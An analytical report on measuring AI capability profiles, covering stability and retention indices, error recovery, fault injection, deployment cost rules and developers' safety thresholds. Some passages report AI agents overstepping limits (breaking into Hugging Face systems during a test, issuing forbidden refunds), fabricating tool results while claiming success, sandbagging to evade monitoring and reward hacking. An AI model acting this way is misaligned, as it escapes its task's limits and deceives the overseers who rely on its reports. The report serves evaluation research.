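Reynolds proposes a *profile stability index* to summarise how well the pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists when testers repeat or alter the tests. Testers first measure all the domains under normal conditions, then repeat the tests after a delay, with less software support, or with reworded and less familiar questions. Each condition produces a new profile.

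For each changed condition *j*, they calculate *r*ⱼ, the correlation between the original scores and the new ones. Correlations don't average well, so Reynolds converts each one to *z*ⱼ = arctanh(*r*ⱼ), averages the results, and converts that average back to a correlation, *r̄*. The index is

profile stability = (1 + *r̄*) / 2

It ranges from 0 for a completely reversed profile to 1 for a perfectly preserved one, and is 0.5 when the profile has no relation to the original. Reynolds suggests treating values of at least 0.85 as robust and values below 0.3 as highly brittle.

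A correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If System A from the start of this report lost half its score in every area, its contract score would fall from 96 to 48 and its programming score from 97 to 48.5, but the correlation would still be 1 and the index would be at its maximum. Reynolds points out this problem and requires a second number, the new average divided by the old one, capped at 1. In this example it would be 0.5.

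The second number has limits. The table shows both measures for Systems A and B, each under one changed condition, with the average change in their scores for comparison.

| Scores after the change (contracts, arithmetic, programs, facts, stock) | Profile stability | Level | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, halved: 48, 47, 48.5, 47.5, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 39 points |
| System A, reordered: 60, 90, 50, 70, 5 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 23 points |
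| System B: 77, 79, 78, 76, 80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.4 points |

In the second row, programming falls from System A's best area to its second worst, but the index is still 0.94 because the very low stock score dominates the correlation. In the third row, System B's scores change by no more than three points, well within the margin of error for 100 questions. Its index of 0.20 would still count as highly brittle, because its original scores were so similar that chance could easily reverse their order. The index therefore tends to be higher for jagged systems than for even ones.

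Averaging over several conditions can hide one in which the profile changes sharply. Suppose one change to the test leaves the profile almost intact, with a correlation of 0.9999, and another leaves no correlation with the original profile. Converting the correlations to *z* before averaging gives the first result so much weight that the combined index is 0.99. A perfect correlation would have an infinite *z* and break the calculation. Testers who want a summary should report the lowest result next to the average and show the change in each domain with its margin of error.

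Reynolds's advice on choosing the conditions is more useful than the index itself. He suggests publishing the types of change in advance, choosing the specific changes at random, and releasing the details only after the test. Developers would know that a test might shorten the context or reword the questions, but couldn't prepare for the exact version.

### Time and durable learning

Reynolds's delays are 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days, each followed by a fresh session. A delay alone does not affect a model with fixed weights and no stored memory, because nothing in the model changes while it is not running. A lower score a week later would suggest chance, a new version of the model or harness, or the loss of information from the earlier session. Testers should therefore record the exact version and repeat a fixed set of private questions whenever the provider updates the system.

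Delays matter more for a system that is supposed to learn. Reynolds's *durable learning index* measures whether it keeps what a user has taught it. Testers teach the system a fact, procedure or concept and test it immediately. They test it again after each delay in a new session, without tools or the earlier conversation. For each item and delay,

retention = the smaller of 1 and (later score / score just after teaching)

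The index is the average retention over all items and delays. If a system scores 90% on an item just after learning it, then 90%, 60% and 30% at the three delays, its retention is 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and its index for that item is 0.67. As rough reference points only, Reynolds suggests that people might retain about 85% after a day and 70% after a week on similar tasks.

The formula gives credit for guessing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a system that has forgotten everything will still score about 25%, so its index would be 0.25 if it had scored 100% just after teaching. Reynolds excludes items that the system already knows well, but this doesn't remove the effect of chance. Testers could correct for it by also testing the system before they teach it:

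corrected retention = (later score − score before) / (score just after − score before)

The forgetful system then scores zero. Invented facts, such as the opening hours of an imaginary shop, are safer than real ones because the system can't have learned them in training.

The index excludes tools and earlier context, so it will be near zero for any model that can't change its weights or store memories internally. This agrees with GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. A customer whose assistant saves notes between sessions should run the same test with the notes switched on. A second run with some notes missing or wrong would show how much the assistant depends on them.

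Reynolds didn't test either index on a real system. The values in his paper are illustrations, and he says the thresholds need calibration across many models before anyone uses them for regulation. He also proposes a third index, for whether errors shrink over repeated attempts, and combines all three with a geometric mean. His most useful prediction is that, among systems whose ordinary scores are within five points of each other but whose combined stability differs by at least 0.2, the more stable ones will do better on long tasks and perform more consistently for different users within six months of deployment. He accepts that if they don't, this kind of stability adds nothing to an ordinary score.

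## Recovery after an error

Measures such as pass^k record whether each run succeeded, but not whether the system made and corrected mistakes during the run. On long jobs, correcting mistakes can matter as much as accuracy. A warehouse system that enters a delivery of 12 boxes as 21 does no harm if it corrects the figure before anyone acts on it.

### A measure for each stage

After an error, a system has to detect it, correct it and finish the task without lasting damage. Suppose the wholesaler's system processes 1,000 deliveries and makes one error in each of 200. It detects 150 of these errors and corrects 120. Ten of the corrections come too late because the wrong figure has already triggered an order for stock.

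| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Jobs with an error, out of all jobs | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Detection | Errors noticed, out of all errors | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Correction | Errors corrected, out of those noticed | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Clean finish | Jobs finished without damage, out of those corrected | 110 of 120 (92%) |

Multiplying the last three rates gives the completion rate after an error, 55%. If the system completes 95% of the jobs in which it makes no error, then

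relative completion = completion rate after an error / completion rate without one = 55 / 95 = 0.58

The system loses 50 jobs because it doesn't detect the error and 40 at the two later stages, so better checking would help more than better repairs. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds the step of locating the error between detection and correction. A system may detect that its stock total is wrong without identifying which delivery caused the problem.

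Comparing jobs with and without errors can mislead, because hard jobs cause more errors and the system might have failed many of them anyway. Testers can avoid this problem with *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a fault and comparing the result with clean runs of the same jobs. Software engineers used this method long before AI agents existed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one branch of it to Netflix's Simian Army, which caused failures in live systems to check that the service could withstand them.

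Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a similar ratio for injected faults:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, capped at 1

This ratio depends on how many runs contain a fault. If only one run in five did, an agent that never recovered could still score 0.8. Testers should also calculate the ratio for only the runs with a fault. They should report the accuracy without faults too, because an agent that completes 20% of its tasks with or without faults gets a ratio of 1.

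### How errors accumulate

The earlier example of twenty-step jobs is one case of a general formula. If a system makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*P*(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that any unrepaired error ruins the job. With an error rate of 2%, a system that repairs nothing completes a 50-step job 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it repairs four errors in five, 0.4% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, so it succeeds 82% of the time (0.996⁵⁰).

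Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a system without recovery can complete with a given probability *s*, when it gets a share *p* of its steps right:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A system that makes an error on 2% of steps has an even chance of completing 34 steps. If it repairs four in five of its errors, its effective success rate per step, *p*, rises from 98% to 99.6%, and it has an even chance of completing 173 steps.

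Recovery can also make up for a higher error rate, but only if the system can undo its mistakes. Suppose one system makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none, while another makes errors on 10% of steps and repairs four in five of those that can be undone. The table shows how often each completes ten steps.

| Share of errors that no one can undo | Careful system | Careless system |
|---|---|---|
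| None | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 75% |
| 50% | 82% | 54% |
| All | 82% | 35% |

A system that makes few errors and one that makes more but repairs them would score the same on a test of editing drafts, but the first is much better for sending payments. A single completion rate can't distinguish them, so testers need to report the error rate before repair as well as the result after it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

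The formula assumes a constant error rate, which is doubtful because a language model's earlier output becomes part of the text it works from. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

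The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a controlled mix of right and wrong ones. When every earlier answer was right, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Even a repaired mistake could do harm if it stays in the context. If the first mistake doubled the error rate for the rest of a 50-step job, the success rate in the earlier example would fall from 82% to 77%.

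Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Since most leading models now reason before they answer, self-conditioning may be much less common now. But the experiment's accuracy score counts an addition as correct even when the starting total is wrong, so it measures whether old errors cause new ones, not whether the model repairs them.

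When asked to check their previous total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much space. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better, but this is safe only when the model no longer needs them.

A wrong assumption can persist in a similar way. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) divided 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations, including the comparison conditions. On average, the 15 models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces arrived in one message, the models kept 95% of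 their whole-instruction performance, so dividing the instructions into pieces explains little of the drop.

The models often guessed missing details, proposed a solution too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Repeating all the facts at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the facts in one message, 59.1% when they arrived one at a time, and 76.6% when they arrived one at a time and the user then repeated them all in a final message. That final message contained the same facts as the single message, so the earlier conversation probably accounts for the 14-point difference between the two scores.

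Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a failure to convey what the user wants rather than a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this failure substantially reduces the drop. If they are right, a better interface could help without a better model. The models in the original experiment are also more than a year old, so its 39% figure is not an estimate for current models.

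### A model's own errors and other people's

When a model leaves a mistake uncorrected, it may not know the right answer, or it may know but not check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. The measure is

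blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A blind spot of zero means that the model corrects its own mistakes as well as it corrects someone else's. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could often correct the same mistake when it came from someone else, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

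Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. For example, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without the word and 79.3% of the time with it. With reasoning on, the model was right 89.4% of the time. Tsui traces the weakness to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In several common collections, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples that include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

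The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and in some it was negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own answer. The 64.5% is therefore weak evidence about today's leading systems. Tsui also cautions that it reflects the experiment's design, in which the tester wrote the mistake, and isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use. Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

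"Wait" is also less useful when nobody knows whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a second look corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model with 60% accuracy would improve to 73%, but one with 90% would slip to 89.5%, and one with 98% would fall to about 94%, because more accurate models have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. This is consistent with what *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes as a widely cited finding that correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. Tests of self-correction therefore need to include initially correct answers.

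Agents on longer jobs get more chances to notice a problem because they see the results of their actions. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked errors that agents made on their own. The agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) while operating a desktop computer, but from only 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. On the tasks where all three models made errors, their recovery rates were 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%. Most recoveries were quick, although an agent sometimes recognised an error long before correcting it. The models also differed in which tasks they recovered on, so a capability profile should give recovery rates by task family.

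### Why a stronger model can look worse at recovery

Recovery rates can mislead when two systems make different kinds of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The models it tested, including GPT-3.5, are old, but the same pattern could appear in any generation.

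Both hypothetical models in this table correct 60% of slips, such as a misplaced digit, and 10% of misunderstandings.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 70 | 5 |
| Misunderstandings | 30 | 20 |
| Errors repaired | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Errors left | 55 | 20 |

The stronger model has less than half the weaker model's recovery rate but leaves far fewer errors uncorrected. To compare the models' ability to recover, testers would have to give both the same errors or report results for each kind of error separately. For choosing between the models for a job, the number of uncorrected errors is more useful than the recovery rate.

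*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a reason why deeper errors are hard to correct. It distinguishes *reactive* correction, which follows a visible sign such as a contradiction or failed check, from *proactive* correction, in which a model questions an earlier step without any such sign. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in models trained to reason. A misunderstanding can lead to a consistent but wrong answer, with no visible sign to trigger reactive correction.

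Recovery also takes longer to measure in systems that rarely make errors. A system that errs on 1% of steps needs about 10,000 steps to produce 100 natural errors. Testers can inject 100 errors in an afternoon, but they may be measuring how well the system handles mistakes it would never make.

### When a tool fails

Errors in an agent's tools are easier to inject, and they often come with outside feedback, such as an error message. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They injected failed requests, login problems and faulty tool responses with a probability of 20%. Most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, but they differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions.

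Another recent experiment suggests that leading models need little help with obvious faults. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents carry out set tasks in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Gupta injected tool errors, then checked each agent's final response and the files and records it left behind. Some agents got advice on how to recover, while others got a neutral reminder.

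In the main experiment, which planned 1,944 runs, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points in three comparisons. Missing results make the last two inconclusive. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, an older small model, but OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude already completed the tasks where recovery was possible. In a separate study of six related tasks, agents given the revised advice reached the correct end state in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 of 192 for agents given neutral feedback. Advice that sounds sensible can help, have no effect or do harm, so its effect has to be measured against neutral feedback.

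The harness may be partly responsible for a good result. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that several agent frameworks have built-in rules for failed tools. For example, an add-on for Google's framework retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong. If each call had an independent 20% chance of failing, the original call and all three retries would fail 0.16% of the time. Testers who want to measure the model's own contribution should repeat the test with these rules turned off.

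Faults without an error message are a harder test. A search that should return 200 orders might return only the first 50, in the normal format. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a shortened result gives an agent no error to reflect on. Even when an error message was visible, agents in the study sometimes made up the missing information. The paper proposes a monitor that bases its decisions on what the tools returned, not on the agent's reflections. A similar, simple check would compare the number of orders received with the number in the database.

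An agent that invents a result may also report success, so testers need to inspect the database, files or accounts it was supposed to change rather than rely on its final message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) builds on a benchmark with working environments, where testers can check an agent's effects directly instead of only comparing its commands with a list of expected ones.

Recovery can be much rarer when the fault affects the model itself. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied hardware faults that corrupt a model's output. When these faults produced a malformed tool call, the agent completed the task in only 3.3% to 25.9% of runs, depending on the model. Some agents detected that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

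These rates vary so much that "recovers from faults" means little without a description of the fault. Injected faults may also differ from the ones a company will encounter. For example, retrying usually gets past a random timeout but never an expired password. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes an alternative benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which runs agents on live services, where request limits and mismatched data formats arise naturally. Such tests are more realistic but harder to repeat, because the service may behave differently the next day. A company could combine the two approaches by collecting faults from its own records and injecting copies of them.

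### Reynolds's error-decay index

The third index that Reynolds proposes measures recovery over repeated attempts. Testers typically allow five attempts at a task and give feedback after each one except the last. They might say that the answer is wrong, point out a specific error, or simply ask the system to review its work. The index combines two quantities:

improvement *I* = (first error rate − last error rate) / first error rate, or 0 if the result is negative

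backsliding *B* = sum of the increases in the error rate / sum of all its changes, up or down

error-decay index = *I* × (1 − *B*)

Suppose a system's error rate is 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20% on the five attempts. Its improvement is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. The error rate rises once, by 10 points, and the changes in both directions total 80 points, so backsliding is 10 / 80 = 0.125. The index is 0.75 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.66. Reynolds describes backsliding as the share of steps between attempts that made things worse, which would be one in four here, but his formula gives larger changes more weight.

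A system can score well on the index through luck rather than learning. The erratic system from the previous section has a 90% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Reynolds counts only tasks with a first error rate of at least 20%, so when tasks are scored simply as right or wrong, the index includes only those the system failed at first. If each later attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the system will average about 0.85 without using the feedback. Testers could correct for this by comparing these runs with a second group that gets the same number of attempts but no feedback.

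Feedback can also make a task trivial. A system that knows nothing about a four-option question can rule out one option each time it is told only that its answer is wrong. It will reach the right answer by the fourth attempt and, if it keeps that answer, score a perfect 1. The kind of feedback also determines which stages are tested. A system told that its answer is wrong doesn't have to detect the error, and a system shown the error doesn't have to locate it either, so testers should report a separate result for each kind.

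Because the index excludes tasks that the system gets mostly right at first, it can't show whether the system tends to spoil good answers when reviewing them. It also ignores damage done before the correction. An agent that pays the wrong supplier, learns of the mistake and then pays the right one has reduced its error rate from 100% to zero, but the first payment may be lost. The index is therefore better suited to drafts and calculations than to actions in the world. Reynolds did not test this index on a real system either.

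### When trying again does harm

Suppose an agent sends a payment and the bank carries it out, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, concludes that the payment failed and sends it again. If this happened with 2% of 1,000 payments, an agent that always retried would pay 20 suppliers twice and log all 1,000 payments as successful.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests for this kind of failure with 36 workflows from eight areas of business and 36 fault scenarios, with faults at different points before and after an agent changes something outside its own software. The paper argues that traditional benchmarks miss the double payment because they don't include lost confirmations or check for effects outside the test. An agent can avoid paying twice by checking whether the payment exists before retrying. The company can also attach a unique reference to each payment so that the bank rejects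 duplicates.

Testers can learn more about persistence by recording what an agent does immediately after a failure. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, labels these responses. The labels include *inspect* (reading logs or documentation), *adapt* (changing the command before trying again), *loop* (failing repeatedly without meaningful change), and *abort* (giving up). It also identifies exact repeats of a failed command, which are reasonable after a brief network fault but pointless when a file is missing. Two agents with the same completion rate could differ greatly in the time and money they spend on such repeats.

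Sometimes an agent should respond to an error by stopping. If a company's software refuses a refund because the agent lacks permission, an agent that issues it another way completes the task but breaks a rule. *Same Error, Different Recovery* therefore classifies an agent's next action as a retry, a fix or a stop. Tests of recovery should include faults that only a person can resolve, and count it as a success when the agent stops and reports them. Otherwise an agent that issues the forbidden refund will score higher than one that stops.

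## Using profiles in deployment and release decisions

A company with a capability profile still needs a rule for choosing between systems. Suppose it wants a system to answer emails from its suppliers. Of every 1,000 emails, 950 are routine, such as questions about delivery dates, and 50 ask the company to change a supplier's bank details. A failure on a bank request costs 100 times as much as a routine failure. System C succeeds on 92% of each kind of email. System D succeeds on 97% of routine emails but only 60% of bank requests.

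### Three rules for choosing

The company could require a minimum average, require a minimum for each ability, or choose the system with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss = sum over all task families of (number of tasks × failure rate × cost of a failure)

The table counts a routine failure as one unit of loss.

| Per 1,000 emails | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 92% | 95% |
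| Lowest success rate | 92% | 60% |
| Routine failures | 76 | 28.5 |
| Failures on bank requests | 4 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 476 | 2,028.5 |

Both systems would meet a minimum average of 90%, and System D has the higher average. A minimum of 80% for each ability would rule out System D. Its expected loss is also more than four times that of System C.

These results depend on the costs and the mix of work. System D would be the better choice if a failed bank request cost less than about three times as much as a routine failure, or if bank requests made up less than about 0.16% of the emails. Setting a minimum for each ability does not account for either figure, so it would rule out System D even if all failures cost the same, in which case System D's loss would be 48.5 and System C's would be 80.

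Costs can help set a sensible minimum success rate. If a person can handle a bank request for five units, including the cost of any mistakes, a system is worth using only if it fails on fewer than 5% of these requests, and neither system meets that threshold.

Expected loss is the most informative of the three rules, but it depends on good success-rate estimates for the tasks where failure does the most damage. If System C's 92% on bank requests came from 23 successes in 25 tests, its true success rate could be anywhere from 74% to 99%, and its expected loss would be between about 125 and 1,380. The company should therefore make bank requests a much larger share of its tests than they are of its work.

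### Handing the weak tasks to people

If people handle all the bank requests at no extra loss, System C's loss falls to 76 and System D's to 28.5, so System D becomes the better choice. System D is still better if handling each bank request adds five units of loss, with a total of 278.5 compared with 326 for System C.

This works only if the company knows about the weakness and can recognise a bank request before the system acts on it. If a filter catches 90% of the requests and the other five reach the system, the expected loss is 116 with System C and 228.5 with System D, assuming human handling adds no loss. System D is the better choice only if the filter catches more than about 97% of bank requests. That could be difficult if a supplier mentions a new account at the end of a message about a delivery.

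*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* argues that companies should care more about a system's predictability than its reliability, because people can check the tasks they expect it to get wrong. In its example, a company would have to check 50 emails if it knew where the costly failures occurred, but all 1,000 if it did not. Gans similarly argues that better information about an organisation's own work shifts investment towards targeted fixes.

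### Separate thresholds for dangerous abilities

Expected loss is harder to calculate for a catastrophe, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often an AI system would help cause one or how much harm would result. Developers instead use safety frameworks that set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. They assess each capability separately because a weakness in one doesn't offset a strength in another. A model that can break into a power grid is still dangerous even if it knows little about virology. The highest score in a profile therefore matters most when developers assess danger, whereas buyers usually worry about the lowest.

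OpenAI, for example, uses its Preparedness Framework to rate models separately on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to advance AI research). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings for two models that OpenAI launched on 17 November.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
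| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Separate ratings also help developers choose safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. After GPT-6 Astra reached this level, OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

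Developers can also require a minimum standard of behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, despite its greater ability in other areas, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or describing its work.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold still takes judgement. Anthropic considers whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's confidence that Claude Mythos 5.2 is below this threshold. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in ability.

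### Whether unevenness makes systems more dangerous

Morris and colleagues suggest that jaggedness could affect safety in two opposite ways. A system with excellent technical skills but little common sense might cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But a system that lacks an important ability might depend on people to complete a complicated plan, which would limit the harm it could do by itself. Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

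Some evidence about accidents comes from an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which is better at cybersecurity, never tried.

The incident shows that technical skill can lead to harm when a system doesn't stay within the limits of its task. It doesn't show whether the agents misunderstood those limits or recognised and ignored them. Researchers could investigate by asking a model which actions are allowed, then checking whether it takes any others. Astra's result suggests that greater skill need not bring more accidents, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability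 in other settings.

Evidence that a missing ability limits harm is also indirect. thezvi quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing research and analysing data, but it often misjudged which details mattered and how new an idea was. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

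Poor judgement may have made the reports less useful, but the task may also have been too hard for other reasons. Researchers could test this by giving some teams expert advice on the model's weak points and comparing their results with those of teams without it.

Morris and colleagues also expect danger to increase as a system's weakest abilities improve, because a complex attack requires several skills. If an attack needs three skills with independent success rates of 90%, 90% and 5%, it will succeed about 4% of the time. If a tool raises the weakest rate to 80%, the attack will succeed about 65% of the time. A missing ability can therefore provide protection, but that protection can disappear quickly.

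### Arguing that a system is safe because it lacks an ability

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rely on an *inability argument*, which holds that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes direct and indirect versions of this argument. In the direct version, testers check whether a model succeeds at manipulating people. In the indirect version, they try to show that it lacks a skill it would need, such as strategic planning.

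In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between help with making known chemical and biological weapons and help with making new ones. It placed the model only in the first category, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of the second. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

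The strongest inability claims are difficult to prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Testing the system in a single harness can't establish this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument that a model is unable to evade oversight. It lists a serious unresolved objection, which is that tools, memory or accumulated context could give the model this ability after testing. It says there is a strong case for removing the inability argument and relying on controls and other safeguards.

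Even small changes in test conditions can affect scores. *Section 6*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's score on a set of computer tasks as 82%. The score rose to 92.1% with corrections to the test and a longer time limit. A new harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 even more.

The next model may also have an ability that the current one lacks. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached it 75 days later. Developers can sometimes deliberately limit an ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. But the model's successor, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Opus 5 and the specialised Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test Anthropic reported.

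Showing that a system can't do something requires an upper limit on its abilities, but tests usually give a lower one. OpenAI says this of its own results, since different prompts, further training or more time could reveal additional abilities. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. A system with an independent 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

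Testers also have to assume that the model is trying its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, though this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, but the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

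Inability arguments are more convincing when the system falls far short on several different tests despite testers' serious efforts to help it succeed. These arguments should apply only to the model and harness tested, and developers should repeat the tests whenever either changes.

### What system cards report

Developers publish many of these results in *system cards*, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Current cards from OpenAI and Anthropic report far more than an overall average. For example, OpenAI gave separate scores for four tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could help a novice with biological work. The thresholds for three of the tests come from the 80th percentile of experts, and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test comes from experts' most common answers.

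| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

A model may refuse a dangerous question it could answer, so counting refusals as correct guards against underestimating its ability. Counting them this way moves the tacit knowledge result from well below the threshold to above it. OpenAI treats the model as High despite its lower score on published procedures. It also says two of the tests may now be too easy to be informative.

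Cards also report differences between variants. OpenAI tested for some of the most dangerous biological abilities using a "helpful-only" model, which it had not trained to refuse such requests. Anthropic used a similar variant to test whether Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign. Testing these variants gives better evidence of ability than testing the released version, which better shows what users will encounter.

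Reporting on repeated runs is less uniform. The results in *Section 6* are averages over five trials, so they don't show whether the same tasks failed each time. The digest gives the range for one programming test, from 56.4% to 61.4%. OpenAI's tests of resistance to persistent attackers are stricter because a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, which is a form of pass^k.

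Scores from different cards are often not comparable. OpenAI warns that its tests and marking methods change over time, and it corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding an error in the test settings. A useful card therefore needs a version history as well as separate scores.

Independent testing can make it easier to compare models from different companies. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan compares leading systems on 17 criteria. One is *reward hacking*, which means finding a way to score well without doing the assigned task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test used only 25 scenarios, so the rates may be quite different in other kinds of work.

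### The costs of publishing profiles

Public profiles would help buyers apply their own weights and help users avoid assuming that a system with impressive strengths is competent at everything. But Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles could confuse people. They suggest demonstrating a model's weaknesses in tutorials or having the model display a warning when a request falls in a weak area. Developers could test whether profiles help by giving some buyers only an average score and others the full profile, then comparing how well the chosen systems perform on each buyer's work.

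Publication can also encourage developers to train for the test. A higher score is misleading if the model has learned the questions without improving at the ability being tested. OpenAI had a related concern when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known security flaws. The training data might have contained the answers, so the company built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing scores for each task family while keeping most of the items private and replacing them regularly.

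Expense is the hardest drawback of capability profiles to avoid. Testing one model and harness on 20 task families, with 300 items each and five runs per item, takes 30,000 runs. People also have to build the tests and provide comparison scores. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates for one of its four biology tests for novices. Developers can spread these costs across all their customers, but a small company cannot.

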